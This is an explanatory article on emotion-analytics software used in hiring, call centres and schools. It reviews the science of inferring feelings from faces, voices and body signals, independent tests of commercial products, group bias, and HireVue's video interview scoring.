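# Emotion analytics in hiring, call centres and classrooms, and the power it gives institutions

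## What is emotion analytics, and who uses it on whom?

Emotion analytics is software that scores a person's feelings, attitude or attention from face, voice, body signals or words. Suppliers also call it "emotion AI" or "affective computing". Employers use it on job applicants and on staff, notably in call centres, and schools and universities have tried it on students in lessons and online exams. It differs from face identification, which establishes who somebody is. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes the aim of emotion analytics as inferring the feelings, motivations and attitudes of the people pictured.

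The person the software scores is rarely the one who buys it. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) studied 86 patent applications for workplace systems. They call the worker under observation the "target" and the company or person who runs the system or acts on its output the "user". The worker at the screen, who would be the user of most office software, is the target here.

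### Four tasks that share a name

Suppliers describe several quite different tasks as reading emotion, and success at one of them is no evidence of success at another.

The most modest is recognising a facial movement. Researchers often describe such movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks an expression into "action units", each a visible movement such as a raised brow or a pulled-up lip corner. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies, counts nine units in the upper face and 18 in the lower, with further codes for the head and eyes. None of the codes stands for an emotion. To infer happiness from a pulled-up lip corner, a researcher needs a separate set of rules or findings, and the review found studies whose conclusions about emotion did not agree with FACS.

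Inferring an emotion means going from what a face or voice does to what the person feels. In the EU's AI Act, "emotion recognition" refers only to systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of the face (European Commission, *Article 3*). An explanatory note to the Act, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture, unless it is used to infer an emotion. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) describes a prototype that failed at this inference. An executive at the office-rental company WeWork had suggested tracking moods with cameras, but the prototype gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile.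 The camera had presumably detected the smile correctly, but the system was wrong to treat it as a sign of happiness.

Sentiment analysis scores speech or text as positive, negative or neutral, usually from a transcript. It doesn't need a face or a voice. This matters legally because the European ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover inferences from written text, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

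Some systems predict a trait or an outcome, such as conscientiousness or future job performance. They can predict a rating directly from facial movements and word choice, without identifying any emotion. Such a score should be judged by its validity, meaning how well it measures what its supplier says it measures, or predicts what the buyer uses it to predict. For a hiring score, this means checking whether people who score high do the job better. Even perfect accuracy at detecting smiles would not show that they do.

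Products often mix these tasks. Boyd and Andalibi quote a patent that lists "work quality parameters" for employees, including tiredness, stress, anger, disrespect and a negative attitude to work, and suggests that employers use them in deciding on lay-offs and promotions. Tiredness is a bodily state, anger is an emotion and disrespect is a judgement of someone's manners, so each would need its own evidence.

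### From a recording to a decision

Most products follow the same steps, starting with a recording such as a webcam interview, a phone call, a lesson on Zoom or a chat log. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) also lists biological sensors as inputs.

Software then reduces the recording to measurements, a step engineers call feature extraction. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study with 45,231 videos of people's reactions, the researchers' program took one frame per second, cut out the face and scored it on 36 measures, 31 of them action units. They then averaged each measure over the whole video. An expression that lasts half a second can fall between frames, and averaging dilutes it even if a frame captures it. Kift (2015), in *Metadata, and How You Feel*, explains that Affdex, the main product of the start-up Affectiva, calculated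 the proportions between mouth, nose, eyes and eyebrows, then scanned the skin for wrinkles and furrows. Software can also measure a voice's pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, and speech recognition can transcribe the same audio.

Next, a model converts the measurements into a score. It learned to do this from examples labelled with the answer its developers want it to reproduce. Often the label is a human rater's judgement that a face looks angry. In other collections, actors speak a bland sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones, and the label is the emotion they were performing. Neither kind of label records what anybody felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that research on faces has treated separate questions as one: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read the feeling behind them, and how observers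 respond to an expression's appearance regardless of the feeling. A model trained on raters' labels learns how faces look to raters. Buyers may struggle to find out how a model was trained, since most of the patent applications in Boyd and Andalibi's set contained little or no information about training data.

The score may be a single word ("angry"), a percentage for each of several emotions, or a position on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how excited the person is). Some products add a figure for attention.

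In the last step, a person or an automatic rule acts on the score. A mild example of an automatic rule comes from the insurer MetLife, where software tracks call-centre agents' energy, pace and tone and shows a coffee cup on the screen when an agent sounds tired, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. Many of the patent applications present the software's estimate as fact and as grounds for hiring, firing or calling the police. Whether anyone checks the score first depends on the institution. For human review to be useful, the reviewer needs the authority to examine the score and overturn it.

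The chain can produce contradictory results from the same few seconds of speech. Suppose a call-centre agent sighs and says, slowly and flatly, "Of course, I'd be happy to go through that again." The transcript contains "of course" and "happy", so a sentiment model will probably score it as positive. A model that uses only pitch and pace may score the same clip as bored or annoyed. Depending on the product, the supervisor sees one of these scores or a blend of the two.

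When a speaker's words and tone conflict, human listeners often go by the tone, according to research summarised in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026). Some software relies more on the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), Chen, Guo and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on clips that included sarcastic speech. The best result on the sarcastic clips, from a model given both the audio and the transcript, was 42.6 per cent correct. Always guessing the most common emotion would have scored 39 per cent. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) describes the same reliance on words, using synthetic clips such as "I am sad" in a happy voice. Developers have since replaced the models that Chen's team tested, and a call-centre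 supplier may weigh words and tone quite differently. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) proposes a system that separates tone from meaning to handle conflicts such as a resentful "Congratulations on your promotion!"

### Who buys it, and what is at stake

In hiring, employers buy emotion analytics to assess applicants. The typical product is the automated video interview, in which an applicant records answers to set questions and software scores the recording. Some systems have used facial analysis, measuring applicants' facial movements to score them. The job is at stake, and the applicant's only contact with the supplier is typically a link to click.

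In call centres, the employer buys the system to score its own agents, and the results may affect their coaching, pay or employment. Some products also score the caller. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* notes that CallFinder analyses the emotions of both agent and caller. Agents already did emotional labour, which means managing their feelings, or how they show them, because the job requires it. A score gives the employer a way to measure how well they do this.

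In education, schools and universities usually buy the systems and students are the people assessed, though a classroom camera can also capture the teacher. Some systems estimate attention during lessons. Proctoring software monitors students during remote exams and flags behaviour classed as suspicious, which may lead to a lost grade or an accusation of cheating. Individual teachers can also buy tools themselves. MorphCast, which sells emotion analytics for video calls, markets its product to educators with the line "Never wonder again if your students are getting bored".

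In all these settings, the people assessed need something that the buyer controls, so it is hard for them to refuse. Roemmich and colleagues doubt that American workers can meaningfully consent to the monitoring, or protest against it, even when they know about it.

### Before the software

Employers wanted to know what workers felt long before they could buy software for it. Henry Ford's "sociological department" monitored employees' home lives. In the 1920s, as Roemmich and colleagues recount, companies began using surveys and interviews meant to bring out workers' "latent or unconscious sentiments", officially to improve the workplace. Psychological and personality tests were commonplace by the 1960s. By the late 1970s the use of lie detectors was widespread, including the polygraph and the voice stress analyser, a machine that supposedly reads an employee's inner state from the voice.

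The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers in the United States from using lie detectors. Roemmich and colleagues treat it as a notable exception in a history of largely unrestrained expansion. Electronic monitoring was growing over the same years, through keystroke logs, screen captures, phone monitoring and video cameras. It gave employers a steady supply of recordings, and they can run emotion analytics on existing data of this kind without telling staff.

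With older methods, a worker had to fill in a survey or sit down for a polygraph, and so knew that it was happening. Emotion analytics software can score every call that a company already records, so the worker doesn't have to do anything and may not know about it. This is probably the largest practical change from the older methods.

### What is on sale in 2026

Ellen Cushing surveyed the current products in *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* (The Atlantic, May 2026). She tried MorphCast on herself during a meeting with her boss. It rated her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested" and occasionally "impatient", according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*.

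MorphCast built its Zoom app to replace the attention tracking that Zoom removed in April 2020 over privacy concerns, according to MorphCast's *Quick Answers*. During a meeting, the app shows the organiser a table with each participant's name, dominant emotion, attention level and engagement, and it produces a report afterwards. Only the organiser can see other people's data. Participants can decline the analysis and stay in the meeting. The company's suggested uses include job interviews, staff training and online classes. In an interview, the right to decline offers less protection than it seems to, because the organiser can tell from the missing row who declined.

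The Decoder reports that MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area in response to the European ban. By 29 May 2026 it had resumed offering its products in the EU. It forbids illegal uses and holds customers responsible for complying with the law.

Other products in Cushing's survey come built into tools that staff already use. Aware, an add-on for the workplace chat service Slack, monitors messages for "sentiment and toxicity". Microsoft's Azure offers sentiment analysis of internal communications. Imentiv sells emotional analysis for hiring. Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot called Patty that rates how friendly workers are to customers.

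Some of the examples are only prototypes or patents. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness but, according to The Star's *Stressed at work?* (2024), had not decided whether to sell them. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have filed patents for reading emotions or expressions, and Meta has patented a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions. The Irish Times points out that most patents never become products.

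Market forecasts are a poor guide to how widely these tools are used, and are best read as sellers' estimates. The Atlantic cites a forecast that the global market will triple to $9 billion by 2030. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* cites another, of $446.6 billion by 2032. Two more years of growth cannot explain a fifty-fold gap, so the forecasters must be counting different things. An earlier industry estimate that half of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor staff wellbeing by 2024 was also a prediction, not a count. According to the consulting firm Gartner, nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but that figure includes location tracking and keystroke logging, and Gartner gives no separate number for emotion.

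For all these systems, whether the scores are right is a separate question from what they let institutions do. An applicant can lose a job over a wrong score if the recruiter trusts it, and a correct score may be just as unwelcome. Cushing fears software that works, because it would give employees an extra task on top of their jobs, "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful".

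## Can software tell what a person feels?

Most facial products assume that each emotion has a typical expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) point out in *The emotion–facial expression link* that software developers have often taken this link for granted while psychologists were still disputing it. The fullest test of the idea is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five researchers from different theoretical camps. They went through more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. They concluded that people make the expected face more often than chance predicts, but too irregularly for anyone to infer a feeling from it.

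### Four criteria for reading a face

Concluding that someone is happy because they are smiling means reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. It relies on the probability that a person is happy given that they are smiling, p(happy | smile). Experiments usually try to make people happy and count the smiles, which measures p(smile | happy), and the two probabilities can be very different.

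The reviewers accept a reverse inference, from a face to an emotion, only if the face meets four criteria. Reliability is how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion. Specificity is how consistently they don't make it when they don't feel the emotion, so a scowl has low specificity if people also scowl when they are confused or have indigestion. Generalisability means that both results hold in other studies, settings and populations. Validity, which has a narrower meaning here than it does for a hiring score, requires evidence that the person is in the emotional state, preferably evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For reliability and specificity, the reviewers counted rates of 70 per cent and above as strong support for the common view, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak.

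People do not reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, they did so in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, with figures for individual emotions ranging from 11 to 35 per cent.

Specificity is mostly unknown, because few researchers report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it. The documented cases are discouraging. Psychologists long regarded the Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as the mark of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

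On generalisability, the reviewers found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotion. Other studies have tested how such people interpret faces, and some of the results challenge the idea that expressions are universal. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, read the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the universal sign of fear, as a threat.

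Validity is the hardest of the four, since nobody has an objective test for an emotion. Skin conductance, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Most researchers therefore ask participants how they feel and compare the answers with their facial expressions. Self-reports are imperfect too, because people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words, but they at least come from the person who has the feeling.

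People asked to *pose* anger, fear or surprise produce something close to the textbook face with moderate to strong consistency, far more often than people who are feeling the emotion. They are showing what they believe the emotion looks like. This matters for software because many of the pictures used to train and test it are posed, a practice that Dawel and colleagues want researchers to give up.

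### How often do angry people scowl?

Published figures for this finding differ. Barrett put it at "approximately 25 per cent of the time" in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35 per cent. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which Barrett co-wrote, gives about 30 per cent.

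Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a scowl. The 35 per cent includes people who make only some of the movements. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of six emotions and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when only the full expression counted. Including partial expressions raised it to 0.23.

Even on the most generous figure, software that treats scowls as a sign of anger would be unreliable. Suppose it watches a worker for 1,000 moments, the worker is angry in 100 of them, and it detects every scowl. If the worker scowls in 35 per cent of the angry moments and 10 per cent of the others, perhaps from concentration or bad light on the screen, the software would flag 125 moments, and the worker would be angry in only 35 of them.

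| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Not angry | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The alarm goes off 125 times and is correct 35 times, so the probability that a scowling person is angry is 35/125, or 28 per cent. It also misses 65 of the 100 angry moments. The system classifies 845 of the 1,000 moments correctly (35 angry and 810 not), so a supplier could still advertise it as 84.5 per cent accurate, even though a program that never reported anger would be 90 per cent accurate.

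Only the 35 per cent comes from research; the other two inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the worker is angry in just 10 moments out of 1,000, only about 3 per cent of the alarms are correct. If people scowl for other reasons in 2 per cent of moments instead of 10, the share of correct alarms rises from 28 per cent to 66. Using Barrett's 25 per cent in place of 35 lowers the share from 28 per cent to 22. To judge how reliable an anger alert is, a buyer therefore needs to know how common anger is among the people being scored and how often they scowl when they aren't angry, and a supplier's accuracy figure usually includes neither.

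Le Mau and colleagues provide some evidence on the second of these. They studied 604 photographs of professional actors, each responding to a detailed scene, such as a biker leaving a bar as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Volunteers rated the written scenes for 13 emotions, and three trained coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the anger scenes, and half of their scowls came in scenes that were not about anger. Since 128 of the 604 scenes were about anger, a rough calculation gives a scowl rate of about 8 per cent in the rest, not far from the 10 per cent assumed above. Actors in dramatic scenes are an imperfect guide to office workers, and photographs leave out movement.

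### The defenders' reading of the evidence

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in a published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They put the association at up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and found it larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

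The two sides are answering different questions. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly their faces showed the predicted expression. That is a respectable correlation in psychology and good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. Squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in expression account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in reported feeling. This is useful for developing theories of emotion, but it gives an employer very little basis for judging what one applicant felt during one answer.

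Alan Cowen, who founded the emotion-software company Hume AI, and the psychologist Dacher Keltner object more broadly that most of the older studies used small samples and looked for six stereotyped faces, so they may have missed subtler patterns. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, they and their colleagues showed 2,185 evocative videos to people in North America, Europe and Japan, and distinguished at least 21 kinds of emotional experience in the viewers' reports. They could use the facial reactions to each video to predict with "remarkable accuracy" what its viewers felt on average.

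This is a serious reply to the scowl statistics, because a model trained on thousands of natural reactions doesn't have to look for a textbook scowl and may use cues that no psychologist has listed. But the accuracy is for average reactions. If a hundred people watch the same clip, individual differences such as a nervous laugh or a blank stare largely cancel out, leaving the typical reaction. The same study found high variability between individuals. An audience's average reaction is useful to a company testing an advertisement, but a recruiter or supervisor has to interpret one person's face.

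Defenders of the basic-emotion view, which holds that evolution gave certain emotions their own expressions, explain the missing scowls by saying that people follow "display rules" about which feelings to show and suppress or disguise the rest. That may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to score employees. People are especially likely to manage their faces during job interviews and customer complaints, and call-centre agents have to do so as part of their job.

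### Tests of commercial products

Independent researchers have tested several products. In the broadest comparison, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) ran eight programs on 937 videos, some of people posing six emotions and some of people reacting spontaneously. The programs identified the intended emotion in 48 to 62 per cent of cases, well above the roughly 17 per cent expected from random guessing among six options. Human observers did better than all the programs taken together.

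Products can score much higher on easier material. *Facial Expression Analysis with AFFDEX and FACET* (Stöckli, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2018) tested two widely used programs on 600 photographs. Specialists in facial movement had trained most of the people in the pictures to make textbook expressions. FACET named the emotion correctly in 97 per cent of the photographs and AFFDEX in 73 per cent. Both did well on happy faces, but AFFDEX did poorly on fear and anger. The researchers then filmed 110 volunteers looking at pictures chosen to stir feelings, and compared the software's scores with the emotional content of each picture. The match was 55 per cent for AFFDEX, the figure quoted in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (Nyman, Noromies and colleagues, 2025).

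A more recent product, Kokoro Sensor, had trouble even with posed faces. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) asked 40 healthy Japanese adults, aged 18 to 30, to hold a positive, a neutral and a negative expression for 30 seconds each. Participants practised beforehand, the researchers adjusted each participant's position in front of the camera, and the software had only three possible outputs. Its developer says it was trained on more than 14 million videos from 90 countries.

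The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.83 for telling positive from neutral faces, but 0.15 for telling negative from neutral, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet when participants saw the software's result for their negative expression, 85 per cent agreed that it matched what they had meant to show. This may be because people tend to go along with an answer once a machine has given it. If so, asking users whether a score "feels right" is a weak check of its accuracy.

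None of these tests asked people what they felt. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (Marx, Sachs and colleagues, 2025) did, although the study was designed for another purpose. It paired 104 people for video calls. Each participant spent up to two minutes telling the other about a recent experience that had made them happy. They then did the same for experiences that had made them angry and sad, in an order that varied between pairs. FACET scored their faces 30 times a second, and after each story both participants rated their own feelings on a six-point scale.

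| Speaker's story | Own rating of anger | Own rating of joy | Frames scored as anger | Frames scored as joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.7% | 63% |
| Happy | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.6% | 64% |
| Sad | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3% | 51% |

The speakers' own ratings clearly separate the angry stories from the happy ones, but the program's facial scores hardly do, even though it got 97 per cent of posed photographs right.

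Some of the smiling was probably sincere, since the speakers were telling a stranger about mild, remembered annoyances and reported as much joy as anger while doing so. The software did better with listeners. It scored them as joyful most often during happy stories and least often during sad ones, in the same order as their own ratings. It therefore detected positive feeling to some extent, but it detected almost none of the anger and sadness that people reported, which a system for identifying frustrated staff or distressed students would need to detect.

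Nyman and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch when they interviewed 75 students about their wellbeing over a screen. Some students talked to a live interviewer who could respond fairly freely, some to a live interviewer who kept to a script, and some to pre-recorded clips that they believed were live. AFFDEX recorded more joy in the two live groups than in the group watching clips, but the students' own ratings of how pleasant and how energetic they felt rose by similar amounts in all three. The groups were small, and students rated their feelings only before and after the interview, so the questionnaire could have missed brief differences. The simplest explanation is that people smile more at somebody who responds to them, much as the judo winners did. If so, job applicants who record their answers alone in front of a webcam may smile less because nobody is there to respond.

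### What agreement with raters measures

High accuracy figures usually describe agreement between software and people who looked at the same faces. FACET's "evidence score" for anger, for example, gives the odds that an expert human coder would identify an angry expression in a given frame, as Marx and colleagues explain. The coder has never met the person and doesn't know how they feel. According to *Measuring facial mimicry*, AFFDEX works from a database of about 27,000 videos in which human coders had marked the facial movements. It derives emotions from combinations of those movements, using a method that Affectiva doesn't fully disclose.

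Suppose an applicant tends to frown while thinking. Ten raters watch a video of the interview and all choose "annoyed". A model trained on labels like theirs also outputs "annoyed", and it gets a perfect score when tested against ten more raters, though nobody has asked the applicant what they felt. If raters share a mistaken belief about faces, the software learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about psychology experiments, where what researchers call accuracy is often just agreement among observers.

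People across cultures also do not always agree on which emotion a face shows. The psychologist Paul Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s and assigned an emotion to each face, based on what he knew of the situation. When later researchers showed the photographs to Trobriand Islanders, the islanders chose Ekman's labels no more often than chance would predict.

Raters also judge a face differently when they know the situation. Le Mau and colleagues had one group of volunteers judge the actors' faces alone, another the written scenes alone, and a third both together. The third group's answers followed the scene (a median correlation of 0.84) more closely than the face (0.66). Many labellers see only a cropped face, and they might answer differently if they knew the full story.

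Agreement with raters is the right measure when the aim is to find out how somebody comes across. If a call-centre manager wants to know whether an agent sounds friendly to callers, the callers' impressions matter and the agent's private mood does not. Such a score would need raters who resemble the callers, and an honest name for it would be something like "perceived friendliness", since calling it the agent's emotion would be a different and much stronger claim.

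### Voice, bodily signals and context

Voice software faces the same difficulty. Even Keltner, a leading defender of emotional expressions, wrote with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that neither facial movements nor vocal cues correspond one-to-one with emotional experiences, a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote. The usual training labels don't solve this, because an actor's angry sentence is performed, like a posed scowl, and a listener's label is only an impression. A slow, flat voice may come from boredom, tiredness, a head cold, or an agent's wish to calm down a shouting customer. Software can measure the slowness and flatness very precisely, but those measurements don't identify the cause.

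Somebody still has to interpret readings from heart-rate or sweat sensors, even if they look more objective. Barrett and colleagues cite pooled analyses, covering hundreds of experiments, that found no reliable bodily pattern for anger or any other emotion category. Individual experiments often do find patterns, but these differ from one experiment to the next, even when the methods and population are the same. A racing heart in an interview may therefore be useful evidence that something is happening, but poor evidence of what the person feels.

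The best reply to all this is that people don't read emotions from a single channel, and software no longer has to. Current AI models can process video, sound and words together and follow what a conversation is about, so results from face-only programs like AFFDEX and FACET don't automatically apply to them. A worker saying "I'm furious about this rota" is better evidence of anger than any scowl, and it is reasonable to expect that combining signals with context will work better than classifying faces alone.

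In Le Mau's study, the written scene influenced people's judgements more than the face did, though the face still made some difference. Similarly, a model that has processed a ten-minute call in which a customer swore at an agent can guess that the agent is upset, and will often be right. But it could make much the same guess from a written summary of the call. The guess reflects how people usually react to being sworn at, so it will be wrong about an agent who is used to it and doesn't mind. That is the one case where reading that particular agent would have told the employer something new.

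A fair test would separate what software detects in a person's face and voice from what it could infer from the situation. Call-centre agents could rate their own feelings after each call, hidden from their employer because people who fear for their jobs have good reason to report being cheerful. One model would receive the full recording and another only a neutral written account of what happened. If the first matched the agents' ratings no better than the second, the camera and microphone would be adding nothing useful to the written account. Comparing the model with human raters instead, however many there are, would repeat the mistake of treating observers' judgments as a measure of what the agent feels.

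### Differences between groups

An error rate averaged over everyone can hide much larger errors for some people. The best-known evidence about race comes from Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier even after Rhue adjusted for how much each player was smiling. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when the expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles got broader.

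That finding describes two services as they were in 2018, and Microsoft began withdrawing emotion scores from its face service in 2022, so it isn't evidence of how a system sold in 2026 treats Black applicants. It does show that two suppliers released products with this bias, in different forms, and that a customer who looked only at overall accuracy could not have noticed it.

Rhue's comparison also cannot show how often the scores were wrong, because the players did not report their feelings. It did establish that the services scored two groups differently when their smiles were equally broad. That is already a serious problem for an employer, because a Black applicant would have to smile more to get the same result.

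Accuracy also depends on whose faces are in the test pictures. FaceReader and DeepFace, two widely used programs, do much worse on collections of Eastern faces than Western ones, particularly with negative emotions, although they recognise happiness well in both. Stöckli and colleagues used only photographs of white adults, partly because facial software seemed to be most accurate on them. This sensibly made their results comparable with earlier work, but the 97 and 73 per cent figures don't show how the programs perform on anybody else. Cultures also differ in how they express emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that many expressions were more nuanced in Japan than in North America or Europe. Software tuned to broad Western expressions could easily mistake a restrained one for a lack of feeling.

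Researchers also exclude other groups before testing begins. As is normal for a small pilot study, Yoshihara and colleagues excluded anyone with a facial nerve or muscle disorder, a diagnosed psychiatric condition or insomnia, and anyone receiving treatment for stress. But an employer who screens every applicant, or a university that monitors every exam, will score people with facial palsy, depression or a week of poor sleep on a scale that researchers tried out on healthy volunteers in their twenties. Even some healthy people lack certain facial muscles.

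## How have job interviews been scored from faces and voices?

An automated video interview usually begins with an emailed link. The applicant opens it on a phone or laptop, reads each question and records an answer within a time limit, with no interviewer to react or ask follow-up questions. In the interviews studied in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020), applicants answered seven questions, with 30 seconds to prepare each answer and a minute to give it.

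The recruiter gets a list of applicants with scores or grades, and can usually watch the recordings too. When thousands of people apply, few recruiters will watch many recordings. The hotel group Hilton used such interviews for call-centre and reservations jobs, and one of its executives said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the applicants the software ranked highly. Hilton's average hiring time fell from six weeks to five days, according to the Washington Post investigation *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019).

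### From answers to a score

In a structured interview, every applicant for a job gets the same questions, often about past behaviour, such as "tell me about a recent uncomfortable or difficult work situation". *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019) summarises research that found structured interviews predict job performance better than free conversation does. They need no software, since a human interviewer can read out the questions and mark the answers on the same written scale.

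Interview-scoring software turns recorded answers into numbers. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) built a typical system and described it in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*. They asked 511 college students to record answers to six questions for an imaginary job. The software produced nearly 7,900 measurements for each student: about 7,500 of words and phrases, 125 of the voice (such as loudness and small irregularities in pitch), and 250 of facial movements and body motion.

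The program took summary figures for each video, such as the median and the range, and averaged them over the six answers. These averages leave out what the student was talking about at the time, so a smile while greeting the camera counts the same as a smile while describing a colleague's dismissal.

A model then learns which measurements go with a high label. Having far more measurements than people makes this risky. If a developer tested 10,000 measurements that had nothing to do with job performance, about 500 would pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance by chance. The standard protection is to test the model on people whose data was not used to train it, as Booth and colleagues did.

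### What the labels carry over from past hiring

The simplest label for training a model is a rater's judgement. Booth's team had at least three trained raters score each student's personality, apparent intelligence and "hireability", then averaged the scores. A model trained this way imitates a panel of interviewers, including the panel's reactions to things other than the answers.

Leong and colleagues, at the testing organisation ETS, tested how well interview scores could be predicted from interviewees' personal characteristics and surroundings. They used 1,887 recorded answers from mock interviews for an office job, which five raters had already scored. Two other people noted each interviewee's sex, race, age, weight, attractiveness and accent, and the appearance of the room behind them. A model that had only these notes sorted the answers into above and below average about as well as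 a larger model that processed the recordings. On F1, a measure that rewards both finding the above-average answers and not mislabelling others as above average, the two models scored 0.74 and 0.73, compared with 0.68 for calling every answer above average.

This is suggestive, but weaker than it looks, because each interviewee answered eight questions and the same people appeared in both training and testing. A combination like "woman, 26 to 35, Southern accent, bare wall" may fit only one person in the dataset, so the model could have been reproducing raters' scores for that person's other answers. The larger model's predictions also barely matched any of the noted characteristics. The study gives a reason to distrust raters' labels, but it doesn't show that software trained on them reproduces their prejudice.

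Another option is to use the performance of existing staff as the label. HireVue, the best-known supplier, had an employer's current workers sit the interview, from the weakest to the strongest, and matched their recordings with results such as whether they met sales quotas or how quickly they resolved customers' calls. This label is closer to what the employer wants to know. But the employer chose those staff using its earlier methods. If a bank has mostly hired from two universities, the model can learn which of those graduates sell the most, but it has hardly any examples of anyone else. Sales figures also depend on who got the best territory, and existing staff presumably look calmer on camera than applicants who need the job.

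Some developers train models on past hiring decisions, which are easy to collect because every employer has them. Singhania and colleagues warn that such models pass on the bias in existing practice. Past hiring decisions don't show which rejected applicants would have done well, so a model trained to predict them can't learn this.

### HireVue before 2020

HireVue, based in Utah, launched its scoring service in 2014 as an add-on to its video interview platform. By late 2019, more than 100 employers were using the scores, including Hilton and Unilever, and the software had analysed more than a million applicants. The platform as a whole had over 700 client companies and nearly 12 million interviews. Many clients, including Goldman Sachs, used the videos but not the scores.

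HireVue's chief psychologist told Harwell that a standard 30-minute interview had half a dozen questions and could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29 per cent of the score, and the applicant's words and voice made up the rest. The software used the face to estimate, for example, how excited applicants seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers. The second estimate predicts conduct in a situation the applicant isn't in, so it requires an even larger inference from facial movements than estimating an emotion does.

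Employers received a report on each applicant's "competencies and behaviors". It covered willingness to learn, conscientiousness and responsibility, and "personal stability", which meant coping with irritable customers or colleagues. HireVue then sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers by their "likelihood of success". Employers could still pursue bottom-tier applicants, but several said they mostly focused on the top tier. A Chicago charity, Re:work, used the same assessment to decide which unemployed people to admit to its training course.

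In an undated statement on bias, HireVue described facial expressions as "a very small percentage of the characteristics" that its models reviewed. Facial expressions could still have made up 29 per cent of the score, because a few inputs can have a large effect on it. In Booth's system, only about 3 per cent of the measurements were visual. A buyer who wants to know how much an applicant's face matters should ask how much of the score depends on it, because the proportion of inputs that are facial reveals very little about that.

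The same statement claimed that HireVue predicted performance more accurately than human evaluators did. The company declined to make the system available for an independent audit, though it said it was exploring one, so outsiders could not check the claim. Applicants did not get their scores, and HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, called the scores "not relevant" to them.

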